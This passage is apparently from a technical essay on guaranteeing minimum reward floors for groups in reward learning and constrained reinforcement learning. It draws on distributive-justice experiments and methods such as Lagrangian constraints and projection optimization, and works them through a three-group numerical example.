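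In the basic design, subjects read about the principles and had to pass a test on them. They then made four choices alone. After each choice, they drew a slip that assigned them at random to an income class, and they earned $1 for every $10,000 of that class's income. The slip also showed what they would have earned under the other principles.

The subjects then discussed the principles in groups, usually of five, for about 25 minutes on average. They were free to propose other principles before voting by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted the chosen principle and assigned each member to an income class at random. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The groups did not know which distributions were available, and the stakes were higher than in the practice rounds.

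Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied this design to test whether the results depended on its details. In some sessions they widened the gap between the best and worst outcomes, or gave subjects a $40 credit and framed the outcomes as losses from it. They removed every reference to justice from one version, in case subjects were trying to please them. In another, subjects earned their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes and then paid taxes to support the floor. Some groups in those sessions decided by majority vote.

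Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose maximin. Ten chose the highest average, and about three in four chose the highest average subject to a floor. The floor was the most common choice at all four universities. In the discussions, subjects worried that without a floor, people would go hungry or be unable to escape poverty, but also that too high a floor would weaken the incentive to work. Most saw a limit on the income gap as an unnecessary restriction on high earners.

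The philosopher R. M. Hare had already explained why a floor might appeal to people in Rawls's original position, in a passage that Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote. We insure our houses against fire because losing a house with no money to replace it would be a calamity. This is a reason to rule out calamities, but not to make the worst outcome as good as possible regardless of what we give up, as maximin requires.

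### How the groups agreed on an amount

A group that chose a floor also had to agree on how high it should be, because no formula set the amount. The average floor was $10,269 in Manitoba, $10,983 in Maryland and $11,272 in Florida, slightly above the poverty level of about $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer use for comparison. In Warsaw it was $19,733. Floors also varied between groups at the same university, with standard deviations of about $2,600 to $4,400. Two groups in Maryland tied the floor to the average income instead of setting a fixed amount.

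The students therefore agreed much more readily on having a floor than on how high it should be. They also had a better starting point than a developer does, because they had some idea of what an income of $10,000 can buy, whereas nobody knows what a reward of 1 means until someone has checked which responses receive it. But a developer can estimate what they would give up by setting each floor, while the students had to choose theirs without seeing the available distributions.

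### Replications and contrary evidence

Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa ran the Warsaw sessions as a replication, which showed that the preference for a floor was not limited to North America. Seven Polish groups failed to agree on any principle, but the Polish experimenters ended discussion after five minutes, whereas the North American groups could continue for as long as they liked. Every group without that time limit reached agreement when the rules required unanimity.

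Experiments with other designs have also found little support for strict maximin. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) had individuals divide money without knowing which share they would get, and only about 14% behaved as the difference principle requires.

Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, found more support for maximin. They asked subjects recruited online to choose between pairs of distributions, each with at least seven people and hypothetical incomes modelled on those in the United States. The subjects tended to choose the distribution in which the poorest person had more, but showed little concern for low incomes above the very bottom. Maximin predicts this, but the result does not rule out a floor, because someone who wants everyone to reach $15,000 will also prefer a bottom income of $12,000 to one of $10,000. To tell the two apart,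 we would need pairs in which the poorest person already has a comfortable income.

The experiments by Frohlich and colleagues are good evidence that people like a floor when they might be the one who needs it. They are weaker evidence about extreme groups. The floor-constrained average was the natural compromise on the list, which may have helped it in a vote that had to be unanimous. More importantly, nobody in the experiments was hard to help, since a dollar was worth the same to whoever received it. Subjects never had to decide what to do about a person who would stay below the floor no matter how much was spent, so they endorsed a floor without choosing among the three rules for people below it.

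### From individuals to groups

Frankfurt and Crisp wrote about individuals, and the students in the experiments were thinking about their own incomes. A floor on V_g applies to a group's average, so some members can be below the floor even when the group meets it.

Hertweck and colleagues show that comparing a group's average with the line can give badly wrong results. In their example, one group has 95% of its people just above the line and 5% far below it, while the other has 95% just below the line and 5% far above it. Suppose the line is 5. If the first group's members have 5.2 and 0, its average is 4.94, so it fails the test. If the second group's members have 4.8 and 20, its average is 5.56, so it passes, although 95% of its members don't have enough. Maximin also has this problem when it uses group averages, since it can overlook very badly off people in a group that does well on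 average.

To fix this, Hertweck and colleagues compare the share of each group that is above the line. In this example the shares are 95% and 5%, so the second group is disadvantaged. Equal shares are not sufficient, since the shares would also be equal if only 1% of each group reached the line. The researchers therefore use two tests, one for whether enough people overall reach the line and one for whether those who miss it are spread fairly across groups. Their argument is about groups of people and rests on constructed examples, not an experiment with a trained model.

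Another drawback of demanding equal shares is that a system can achieve equality by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), which covers systems that decide matters such as whom to hire or lend to. They propose a minimum rate for every group instead of an equal rate. The rate could be the share of a group's members who receive a favourable decision, or the share of its qualified members who do. Once every group has reached the minimum, nobody has to do worse for the sake of equality.

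Hertweck and colleagues combine this proposal with their own. A developer could require that at least 90% of every group be above the line, even if the share differs between groups. This is closer to sufficientarianism than a floor on the average is, but it defines the floor with two numbers, the line and the required share. It also ignores how far below the line the remaining 10% are, so a developer who cares about that would have to measure it separately.

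In reward learning, V_g hides variation among a group's members, because one reward model represents them all, and variation among responses, because it averages over them. In the two-response reading of the three-group example, C meets a floor of 1 at x = 0.5 because its average reward is 1, but half the responses its members receive are worth 2 to them and the other half are worth nothing.

To apply a minimum share to people, a developer would need individual satisfaction scores that can be compared between people. Small groups would again be the hardest to measure. If 18 of 20 sampled members are above the line, the estimated share is 90%, but its standard error is about 7 percentage points.

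## A guaranteed floor for every group as a constraint in reinforcement learning

A developer who has chosen a floor for each group still needs a training procedure that meets it. The usual approach treats the floors as constraints and penalizes the policy for violating them. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for very large numbers of groups.

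In this setting, an agent moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. Every state belongs to one or more groups, and those groups receive the reward earned there. The agent might be planning disaster relief, with neighbourhoods as states. It must maximize total reward while giving every group a reward of at least f, the floor.

All groups share one reward function here, so they compete for the agent's time but agree about what is good. In reward learning, each group has its own reward model, which scores every response. The mathematics of the constraints still applies, because it depends only on the group rewards V_g.

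The groups can overlap. A policy that meets the floor for each race and each gender separately can still miss it for women of one race. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a billion combinations to protect. The method by Eaton and colleagues doesn't have to list them all, because it needs only a subroutine that finds the group furthest below its floor. When the groups are combinations of this kind, the method's running time grows with the logarithm of their number.

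If there are many groups, a floor common to all of them has to be very low. For example, ten yes-or-no attributes divide the states into 1,024 non-overlapping groups. The groups' rewards add up to the total reward, so a common floor can't exceed 1/1,024 of the total. Eaton and colleagues allow a different floor for each group, which would let a developer set lower floors for small groups.

### Multipliers as prices

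The method combines the total reward and the floors in one expression, the Lagrangian:

V_total + Σ λ_g (V_g − f_g).

Each λ_g is a nonnegative multiplier. A group below its floor lowers the expression, and a larger multiplier lowers it more. At the solution, a floor's multiplier is the rate at which total reward would rise if that floor were lowered slightly, and a group strictly above its floor has a multiplier of zero.

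In the three-group example with a floor of 1, A and B have reward to spare, so only C's multiplier matters. The Lagrangian is then

20 − 18x + λ_C(2x − 1),

and raising x changes it at a rate of 2λ_C − 18. The best choice is x = 0 if λ_C is below 9 and x = 1 if it is above 9. Only λ_C = 9 is compatible with the constrained solution, x = 0.5, where the rewards are (5, 5, 1) and the total is 11. The direct calculation agrees, since A and B each lose five units for every unit C gains, so the total falls by 9.

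When the multipliers are fixed, the learning algorithm solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reweighted reward. In Eaton and colleagues' setting, the weight on a reward earned in a state is one plus the sum of the multipliers of all groups that contain the state. In the three-group example, C's reward has a weight of ten and the other groups' rewards have a weight of one.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

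Nobody knows the right multipliers in advance, so Eaton and colleagues find them through a repeated game between two algorithms, a learner and a regulator. In each round, the learner picks the best policy for the average of the multipliers so far. If the average of the learner's policies so far meets every floor, the regulator sets all multipliers to zero. Otherwise it puts a preset maximum multiplier on the most violated floor. The final result is a mixture of all the learner's policies, and the system draws one at random for each episode.

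Suppose the multiplier on C's floor has a ceiling of 25, and the floor is 1. The learner then switches between x = 0 and x = 1, and the regulator switches the multiplier between 0 and 25. In the long run, the learner picks x = 1 half the time and the regulator penalizes C's shortfall in 36% of rounds, so the average multiplier is 9.

This procedure, called fictitious play, always converges but can be extremely slow in the worst case. Eaton and colleagues also give versions with guarantees on running time, but they used fictitious play in their experiment because it is simpler.

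### The experiment on a network

The experiment used a small artificial network in which well-connected nodes tend to attract new links. The agent started at a random node and could follow a link or stay put at each step. Nodes fell into three groups by number of links, and each step earned a reward of 0.1 at the least connected nodes, 0.2 at the middle ones and 0.3 at the most connected. Without floors, the best policy is to go to a well-connected node and stay there, which leaves the other two groups with almost no reward.

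Eaton and colleagues then required an average reward of 0.04 per step for every group and capped the multipliers at 25. In each round, the regulator estimated the groups' rewards from 500 episodes. All three groups reached the floor after a few rounds and stayed there. The middle group contained only one node, so the agent had to spend a lot of time at it. In further runs with higher floors, total reward fell and the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal.

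If we ignore travel between nodes, the agent has to spend roughly 40% of its time in the poorest group and 20% in the middle one to meet the floor of 0.04. The total is then at most 0.20 per step, compared with 0.30 without floors. The floor was feasible because it was below the maximin value of about 0.055.

No group in this network was as extreme as C in the three-group example. Each unit of reward for the poorest group lowers the total by about 2, compared with 9 for C. The groups were sets of nodes, not people or reward dimensions. They also did not overlap, so the experiment didn't test the method on the huge families of groups for which Eaton and colleagues designed it.

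### Floors met only on average

In the three-group example, the learner's two policies have rewards of (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Neither meets all three floors. An equal mixture meets them on average, because C's surplus of 1 under the second policy cancels its shortfall of 1 under the first. But if the system draws the first policy for the only episode that affects C's members, they receive 0, which is below their floor.

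Eaton and colleagues propose penalizing only the shortfall, which is the positive part of each violation, and giving no credit for surpluses. If we calculate the shortfalls for each policy and then average them, every group has an average shortfall of 0.5 under the mixture, so the mixture fails. The average can be zero only if every policy in the mixture meets the floors by itself.

This changes the learner's choice too. With a price λ_C on C's shortfall, the learner maximizes

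20 − 18x − λ_C · max(0, 1 − 2x),

and for any price above 9 the best policy is exactly x = 0.5, because C's reward above the floor earns no further credit. The learner no longer has to jump between extremes. But this objective is not a sum of separate rewards for each step, so standard reinforcement learning doesn't fit it exactly, and Eaton and colleagues have to work with estimated violations.

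Their formal version of the remedy is weaker than the idea behind it because it takes the positive part after averaging over the mixture. They note that the same mixtures remain feasible. The equal mixture still passes because it gives C an average of 1. A developer who wants every policy to meet the floors has to take the positive part for each policy separately.

### When the floor is out of reach

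No policy can meet a common floor of 2, because the maximin value is only 1.67. With this floor, the regulator finds a violation in every round. Without a ceiling, the multipliers grow forever, the total reward counts for less and less, and the policy approaches the maximin solution, x = 5/6.

With a ceiling, the learner ends up maximizing the total reward minus the ceiling times the largest shortfall. C has the largest shortfall as long as x is below 5/6, and in that range the objective changes with x at a rate of (2 × ceiling) − 18. If the ceiling is below 9, the best policy is therefore x = 0, which gives C nothing. If it is above 9, the best policy is x = 5/6, which gives everyone 1.67, below the floor.

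The mixture of average and worst-group reward jumps in the same way. When the floor cannot be met, subtracting the largest shortfall is the same as adding the lowest reward, apart from a constant. A ceiling of 9 corresponds to χ = 0.75.

A ceiling that is too low also leaves a feasible floor unmet. With a floor of 1 and a ceiling of 8, the learner still scores higher by taking the penalty and giving C nothing. A developer therefore has to set the ceiling above the penalty needed to enforce the floor, without knowing that penalty in advance.

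A hard floor limits an extreme group's influence only while the floor is feasible, and the limit weakens as the group gets harder to please. With a floor of 1, group C's share of the adjustment grows from 50% to 90% as its best possible reward falls from 2 to 1.11. Below 1.11, the floor is infeasible, and what happens to C depends on the ceiling.

Eaton and colleagues point out that a floor of zero is always feasible in their setting because rewards are never negative. Learned rewards have an arbitrary zero, so a floor of zero may not be feasible for them.

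### Constrained training of language models

Developers of language models have mostly used constraints to balance helpfulness and safety. In 2023, Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which maximizes a helpfulness reward while limiting a separately learned harm score. It alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier that weights the safety constraint. Huang and colleagues object that such methods take a lot of computation and are often unstable. Each update to the multiplier should be based on the best policy for its current value, but after one small training step the model may still be far from that policy.

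Their own method finds the multipliers before any training. It uses a formula for the highest value that the Lagrangian can reach, with the drift penalty included, at each setting of the multipliers:

D(λ) = τ · ln E_ref[exp((r + Σ λ_j h_j)/τ)],

where r is the main reward, h_j is the amount by which a response exceeds the j-th required level, and the average runs over the reference model's responses (and then over prompts). The best multipliers are those that make D as small as possible. Finding them is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint, and developers can solve it with a stored set of scored responses. They then train the model once on the weighted sum of rewards.

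The two-response version of the three-group example shows how this works. With a floor of 1 for C and an evenly split reference model,

D(λ_C) = τ · ln(½e^((20−λ_C)/τ) + ½e^((2+λ_C)/τ)).

This is lowest at λ_C = 9, where the two exponents are equal. Its minimum value is 11, the total reward at x = 0.5.

Huang and colleagues also state each requirement as a margin over the reference model instead of an absolute level. If someone adds 10 to C's reward for every response, the trained model and the reference both gain 10, so the margin doesn't change. The choice of zero point therefore no longer matters, though the choice of unit still does. In the example, the evenly split reference gives C a reward of 1, so a floor of 1 is the same as a margin of zero. But the same margin guarantees less to a group that the reference model serves poorly. If the reference chose C's response only 1% of the time,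 a margin of zero would guarantee C a reward of only 0.02.

The method assumes that some policy exceeds all the required levels at once. If the levels are infeasible, D has no minimum, and the multipliers grow without limit. Minimizing D takes little compute, so a developer could notice the problem before training the model. However, the test relies on stored responses. If none of them pleases C, a floor will look infeasible even if further training could produce responses that do.

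*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. "Group" in the name refers to those responses, not to people. Each constraint is a yes-or-no test, and the developer sets how often the model must pass it. This is closer to requiring a minimum share of passing responses than to setting a floor on an average score.

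In this method, the weights on the constraints and the main reward add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier of 9 on C's floor would give that floor a weight of 0.9 and the main reward a weight of 0.1. Although the weights are bounded, the multiplier can grow without limit as the main reward's weight shrinks toward zero. The method therefore has no mechanism for dropping an extreme group's floor when it can't be reached.

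Girgis and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes, requiring it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99% of cases. On real test scenes, the share that stayed on the drivable area rose from 78.9% to 92.8%. Collision avoidance barely changed, from 95.3% to 95.7%, and correct direction rose from 97.8% to 98.9%. All three were still below 99%, and the score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. The same kind of training with a reward that dropped to zero whenever the model broke any rule, and so gave no credit for breaking fewer rules, kept the model on the drivable area in only 80.0% of scenes.

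In another test, models solved grade-school mathematics problems. The main reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness and format. The seven-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly and used 257 tokens on average. GDPO, an earlier method for training on several goals, reached 76.8% with 127 tokens. Like the work on helpfulness and safety, these tests show that constraints can prevent gains on one reward dimension from lowering another, but the tests don't involve groups of people with conflicting preferences.

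In one variant of the driving test, Girgis and colleagues added up the weighted rewards and then divided the sum by its standard deviation. The multiplier gave the drivable-area constraint almost all the weight, yet the model still missed the target during training. When they standardized each reward separately before adding them up, the model responded quickly. A multiplier near its maximum can therefore result from the training procedure and doesn't prove that a floor is infeasible.

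### A multiplier at its ceiling

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender serving 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using US income data for the starting population. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and wealthier groups apply for more loans, so a group's early lead tends to grow. The lender maximizes profit plus a fairness term, whose multiplier rises after each round that breaks the fairness constraint and falls after each round that meets it. The paper reports that the multiplier hit its ceiling.

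One version limits the gap in average wealth between men and women to 12% of the overall average. Its multiplier "rises to the cap and then moves between floor and cap", where the cap is 10 and the "floor" is the multiplier's own minimum, near zero. The constraint looks feasible, because the multiplier falls only when the lender meets the limit, and by at most 0.1 per round, so a fall from 10 to the minimum takes at least about 100 rounds of compliance. However, the constraint limits inequality and doesn't guarantee each group a minimum wealth.

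The swings still hurt both profit and fairness. When Palit and colleagues replaced the learned multiplier with a fixed weight of 1.87, the final wealth gap fell from 72 to 47 and profit rose from 1.3 million to 4.9 million. They say the learned multiplier did worse because it enforced fairness either at full strength or not at all. A fixed weight avoids this but does not guarantee any particular limit.

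Another version comes closer to the infeasibility problem. It requires the wealth of whichever group is poorer to grow by at least 0.025 average loan gains per member in each round. The lender favoured women, who started out poorer, until they were far wealthier than men. By then it was approving every applicant. In the last 100 rounds, about 2.8% of men received a loan per round. If roughly 85% of them repaid, men's wealth grew by about 0.024, just below the requirement.

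Men were applying so rarely at that stage that the lender could not approve more of them. Palit and colleagues had chosen thresholds that could be met, so the lender's earlier decisions seem to have put this one slightly out of reach. The groups here are simulated people and the outcome is wealth, not a preference reward. But a language model could have a similar problem if a poorly served group stopped using it and so stopped supplying preference data.

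### Floors that relax at a price

A developer can also let the optimizer lower a floor and charge a rising price for doing so. Hounie and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name resilient constrained learning. As *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains, the method relaxes each constraint until the gain in the main objective from relaxing it slightly further equals the extra cost. A common choice is a quadratic cost. For group floors, the policy then maximizes

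V_total − (κ/2) Σ u_g², subject to V_g ≥ f_g − u_g,

where u_g is the amount by which the optimizer lowers group g's floor and κ sets how expensive that is. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives the solution for this cost, which is u_g = λ_g/κ. The higher a floor's price, the more the optimizer lowers it.

In the three-group example, the Lagrange multiplier on C's floor is 9. With κ = 18, the optimizer lowers C's floor from 1 to 0.5, which gives x = 0.25 and rewards of (7.5, 7.5, 0.5). Neither maximin nor the mixture of average and worst-group reward could single out a compromise like this. The method also handles the infeasible floor of 2 by lowering C's floor to 1.5, which gives x = 0.75 and rewards of (2.5, 2.5, 1.5).

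The next table shows C's share of the adjustment under each rule as C becomes harder to please. The common floor is 1 in every column except maximin.

| C's best possible reward | Maximin | Floor, no ceiling | Floor, ceiling of 25 | Relaxed floor, κ = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
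| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Only the relaxed floor reduces C's share gradually. A ceiling on the multipliers also penalizes a shortfall, but at a constant rate per unit, so the optimizer meets either all of C's claim or none of it. With the relaxed floor's quadratic penalty, the first bit of shortfall adds almost nothing and each further bit adds more than the last.

C still ends up with nothing when raising its reward by one unit lowers the total by more than κ times the floor, which is 18 here. The relaxed floor is therefore no guarantee, and a developer who considers some level of service essential would need a hard floor at that level. Choosing κ means deciding how much of the other groups' reward to give up to avoid a shortfall, and the answer depends on the units of the learned rewards.

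The published applications don't help with that choice. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* limits the error at each time step of a forecast, and *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* requires each layer of a network to improve on the previous one. Neither involves groups of people or learned preferences.

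## Projection optimization: training toward a target set of acceptable rewards

A relaxed floor still needs a main objective beside it, usually the total reward. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) removes that need. The developer specifies which combinations of rewards are good enough, and training moves the policy as close to that region as it can. Xiong and Singh designed and tested the method for reward dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the mathematics applies equally when each reward belongs to a group of people, as in the three-group example.

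### What a target set contains

A policy's rewards can be written as a list, or vector, such as (5, 5, 1) for groups A, B and C at x = 0.5. The target set contains all the vectors the developer would accept. Xiong and Singh define it with a weighted power mean:

(Σ α_i V_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c,

where the weights α_i add up to 1, c is the required level and p is at most 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of p give more influence to low rewards, and as p goes to minus infinity, only the lowest reward matters. For the vector (5, 5, 1) with equal weights, the average is 3.67, the geometric mean (the limit as p goes to 0) is 2.92 and the minimum is 1. If c = 2, a developer who uses the average or the geometric mean accepts this vector, and one who uses the minimum rejects it.

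With the minimum, the target set contains every vector whose components are all at least c, so c is a common floor. The nearest acceptable point is then easy to find, because we only have to raise each reward that is below c to exactly c and leave the others alone. Mathematicians call this step projection. The squared distance between the policy's rewards and the target set is therefore

Σ max(0, c − V_g)² = Σ s_g²,

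the sum of the squared shortfalls. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones. A single shortfall of 3 adds 9 to the sum, while three shortfalls of 1 add only 3.

### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the average reward vector of the policies found so far.
2. Project that vector onto the target set.
3. Take the direction from the vector to its projection. With a common floor, this is simply the list of shortfalls.
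4. Train a policy on the sum of the rewards, weighted by that direction, and include it in the average.

Each group's shortfall s_g is the right weight because a small rise in V_g reduces the squared distance at a rate of 2s_g. A group twice as far below the floor gets twice the weight, and a group above the floor gets none. Each round is ordinary training on one weighted reward, although the goal is not a weighted sum.

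In the three-group example with c = 2, training starts at x = 0, where the rewards are (10, 10, 0). Only C has a shortfall, so the next policy is trained for C alone and has x = 1. Averaging the two policies gives (5, 5, 1), which still leaves only C short. After five rounds of training for C, the average reaches x = 5/6, where every group has a reward of 1.67 and a shortfall of 0.33. The weights are now equal, which favours A and B, so the next policy has x = 0. The average then oscillates in ever smaller steps and settles at x ≈ 0.80, where A and B each have a shortfall of 0.04 and C has one of 0.39. C's weight there is ten times that of A or B, which exactly offsets the ten points that A and B together lose for each point C gains.

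The idea goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, who showed in 1956 when a player in a repeated game can steer average payoffs into a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, turned this into a training method for agents whose behaviour is measured in several ways. In their grid-world test, an agent had to keep its route short, rarely hit rocks and spread its visits evenly over the grid. Their method returns a mixture of policies and draws one at random for each episode. Like the mixtures of Eaton and colleagues, this mixture can therefore meet a floor on average even if no single policy in it does.

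Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, developed the version that Xiong and Singh build on. They point out that a target set chosen to suit an application may be unreachable. Their algorithm doesn't need to know in advance whether the set can be reached. If the closest achievable distance to the set is δ, the distance after K episodes exceeds δ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√K. This is a practical advantage over hard floors, whose multipliers grow without bound when the floors are infeasible.

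These guarantees are weaker for language models. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Blackwell's result assumes an exact best response in every round, which a neural network trained on learned estimates does not provide.

### Reusing trained models

Training a large language model from scratch in every round would be expensive. Xiong and Singh avoid most of this cost by training one policy for each reward and then combining those policies. The exact solution for training with a drift penalty explains why this works. If π_i is the best policy for reward i alone, then the best policy for a weighted sum, with weights w_i that add up to 1, is proportional to

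Π π_i(y)^(w_i).

Changing the direction changes only the exponents. In the two-response version of the three-group example, combining the individual groups' policies gives the same x as training directly on the weighted sum.

Xiong and Singh call their practical algorithm nearly training-free once the individual policies exist. It also averages the directions from all rounds into one set of weights, so a developer deploys only one model. The algorithm saves less training when there are many groups, because each group needs its own trained policy.

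### Targets that many policies meet

For any target up to the maximin value, which is 1.67 in the three-group example, some policy meets the target and the distance is zero. When the target is below that value, many policies tie, as they do when a floor is the only rule, and the loop does not rank them. With c = 1, a starting model at x = 0.9 stays there, although A and B could each get 5 without pushing C below 1.

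Choosing among these policies requires a second objective. Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest treating that objective as one more measurement and searching for the highest level at which the enlarged target can still be met. If the target requires a total reward of at least R as well as a floor of 1, the highest feasible R is 11. Only x = 0.5 meets that target, and a hard floor gives the same solution.

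Yu and colleagues instead update two sets of weights at once, one for reaching the target and one for reducing a cost. They prove that the method works if the target set overlaps the achievable rewards and doesn't merely touch them. The example violates this condition when c equals the maximin value, since only one policy then reaches the target.

Another option is to make the second objective the main one from the start. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues maximize a primary objective and set lower bounds on the others. Their method learns directly from recorded preferences and works with models of up to eight billion parameters. The lower bounds again apply to objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not to groups of people.

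### From maximin to total reward

Xiong and Singh prove that a target close to the maximin value recovers maximin. Suppose there are n groups and the target c exceeds the maximin value by a small amount δ. The maximin policy then falls short of c by at most δ for each group, so its squared distance from the target, which is the sum of the squared shortfalls, is at most nδ². The policy that minimizes this distance can't do worse, so none of its shortfalls can exceed √n · δ. When δ is small, every group's reward is therefore at least the maximin value or only just below it. A target slightly below the maximin value gives a similar result, because every policy that meets it gives every group a reward of at least c.

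With c = 2 in the three-group example, δ is 0.33 and the largest possible shortfall is 0.58, so the lowest reward must be at least 1.42. Its actual value is 1.61.

The theorem also gives a way to find the maximin value when nobody knows it. A developer can raise c until the distance no longer falls to zero. But a developer who wants an alternative to maximin will be more interested in what happens further away from that value. For c between 1.67 and about 11.1, the distance is smallest at

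x = (400 − 36c)/408.

| Target c | x | A and B, each | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.96 | 1.61 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 4.61 | 1.08 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 7.25 | 0.55 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.02 | 0.20 | 18.2 |

Raising the target c thus leaves C with less, even though the rule is meant to help whoever falls short. At c = 5, A and B have shortfalls of their own as soon as x exceeds 0.5, and C's shortfall, though much larger, is also much harder to reduce. Once c is far above anything the groups can reach, their shortfalls are all large and nearly equal in proportion, so the weights are almost equal and minimizing the squared distance is nearly the same as maximizing the total reward.

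Varying the target c therefore moves the selected policy from maximin to total reward. Unlike the mixture of average and worst-group reward, it can select any policy in between. A target of about 8.3 selects x = 0.25, with rewards of (7.5, 7.5, 0.5), as the relaxed floor did with κ = 18. However, 8.3 is not a plausible level of "enough" for C, whose best possible reward is 2, so a developer who sets c this way is choosing a trade-off, even though it is expressed as a threshold.

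Separate targets for each group fit the idea of sufficiency better. Targets of 7.5 for A and B and 0.5 for C also select x = 0.25, and every group now reaches its own target. In the squared-distance formula, only c changes, to c_g. The developer then has to justify giving C a target one-fifteenth of the others, in reward units that are partly accidental.

### How much an extreme group can take

Under maximin, C's share of the adjustment rises from 83% to 95% when its best possible reward falls from 2 to 0.5. With a target of 2, C's share stays at about 80%, and with a target of 5 it falls slightly, from 54% to 51%. For a target of c, C's share approaches 1 − c/10 as C becomes impossible to please, which is where A and B exactly meet the target. The others' targets therefore limit C's share, however dissatisfied C remains.

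Like minimizing the plain sum of shortfalls, the method lets C take that much even if C gains almost nothing, because it doesn't count reward that A and B lose above the target. A developer can protect A and B by raising the target, but this also moves the whole solution toward maximizing total reward.

The method is less sensitive than maximin to the arbitrary zero of C's reward. Suppose the fitted reward model gives C three points less for every response. Maximin then moves to x = 1 and leaves A and B with nothing. With a target of 5, x rises only from 0.54 to 0.57, because A's and B's growing shortfalls soon outweigh C's. But adding ten points to C's reward makes x = 0 acceptable, as it does under maximin.

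### Consensus and malfare

Xiong and Singh also extend the method to several groups of users. The groups share the objectives that make up the reward vector, but each has its own target set. One group might accept any policy whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores average at least 2, while another wants both scores to be at least 1. A policy with scores of 1 and 3 satisfies both groups.

The consensus goal is to reach the intersection of all the target sets, which contains only the reward vectors that every group accepts. Each set allows arbitrarily high rewards, so the intersection is never empty, but it may contain no vector that a policy can achieve. In that case, training gets as close to the intersection as possible. Consensus gives a group with a very demanding target set a lot of influence, because no vector is acceptable without that group's approval.

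The other goal is to minimize what Xiong and Singh call malfare, a weighted sum of the policy's distances from each group's target set. The weights let a developer decide how much each group's dissatisfaction counts.

In the three-group example, suppose each group's target set requires only that its own reward be at least 5. The consensus set then requires all three rewards to be at least 5, and minimizing the distance to it gives x = 0.54, as before. Each group's distance from its own set is its shortfall, so malfare with equal weights is the sum of the shortfalls. Malfare is lowest at x = 0.5, where A and B are exactly at their targets and the rewards are (5, 5, 1). Increasing C's weight changes nothing until it is more than ten times that of A or B, at which point the solution jumps to x = 1. Squaring the distances before adding them would remove the jump and, with equal weights, give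 the same answer as consensus.

This multi-group version assumes that the groups agree on the objectives. As Brodkey and colleagues observe, it combines shared reward objectives using weights specific to each group, whereas their own guarantees allow people's utilities to differ in any way. Xiong and Singh's method can represent a group that cares more about harmlessness than helpfulness, but not a group that disagrees with the others about which answers are harmful, unless the developer adds a separate objective for that group's view.

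Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, say the weights can be learned from which objective people choose to give feedback on. Those choices don't determine how much of an objective is enough. When no one can settle on a rule, Shapira and colleagues propose preparing a small portfolio of policies, so that for each rule in a wide range, at least one policy is close to optimal. People can then compare actual policies before committing to a rule.

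### The experiments

Xiong and Singh tested their practical algorithm on the 2023 model LLaMA2-7B, with separate reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. They ran the loop for seven rounds and used 100 samples to estimate the rewards. Their comparison methods included MaxMin-RLHF, which they applied to objectives instead of groups of annotators.

The results for pairs of objectives are mixed. When the aim is to maximize the lower of the two scores, projection optimization does better on harmlessness and helpfulness. But on harmlessness and humor, MaxMin-RLHF reaches a minimum of 1.146, compared with 1.097 for projection optimization.

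Sampling error could be larger than that small gap. If scores for individual responses have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 100 of them has a standard error of 0.1. An error of that size also changes the loop's estimated shortfalls and therefore its next direction. If c is close to the maximin value, both methods optimize toward the same policy, so the comparison mostly measures how well each procedure optimizes. Coming close to MaxMin-RLHF is still useful if a developer can change the target without retraining the model.

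In the tests with two groups, the new method wins most but not all of the comparisons. The "groups" are two aggregation rules, each with its own target set, applied to the same reward scores. No second population supplied its own preferences. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can balance two definitions of a good result, but they don't test whether it can reconcile people who disagree about the responses themselves.

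They also provide little evidence about extreme groups. The objectives stay the same throughout, so we can't see how the other scores change as one objective becomes harder to satisfy.

### Rewards clipped at zero

Power means are difficult to apply to learned rewards because these are often negative. A negative reward has no real square root, for example. Replacing each reward r with max(r, 0) avoids this problem, but Xiong and Singh found that it can make training fail because the gradient vanishes, which leaves the optimizer with no signal about how to change the policy.

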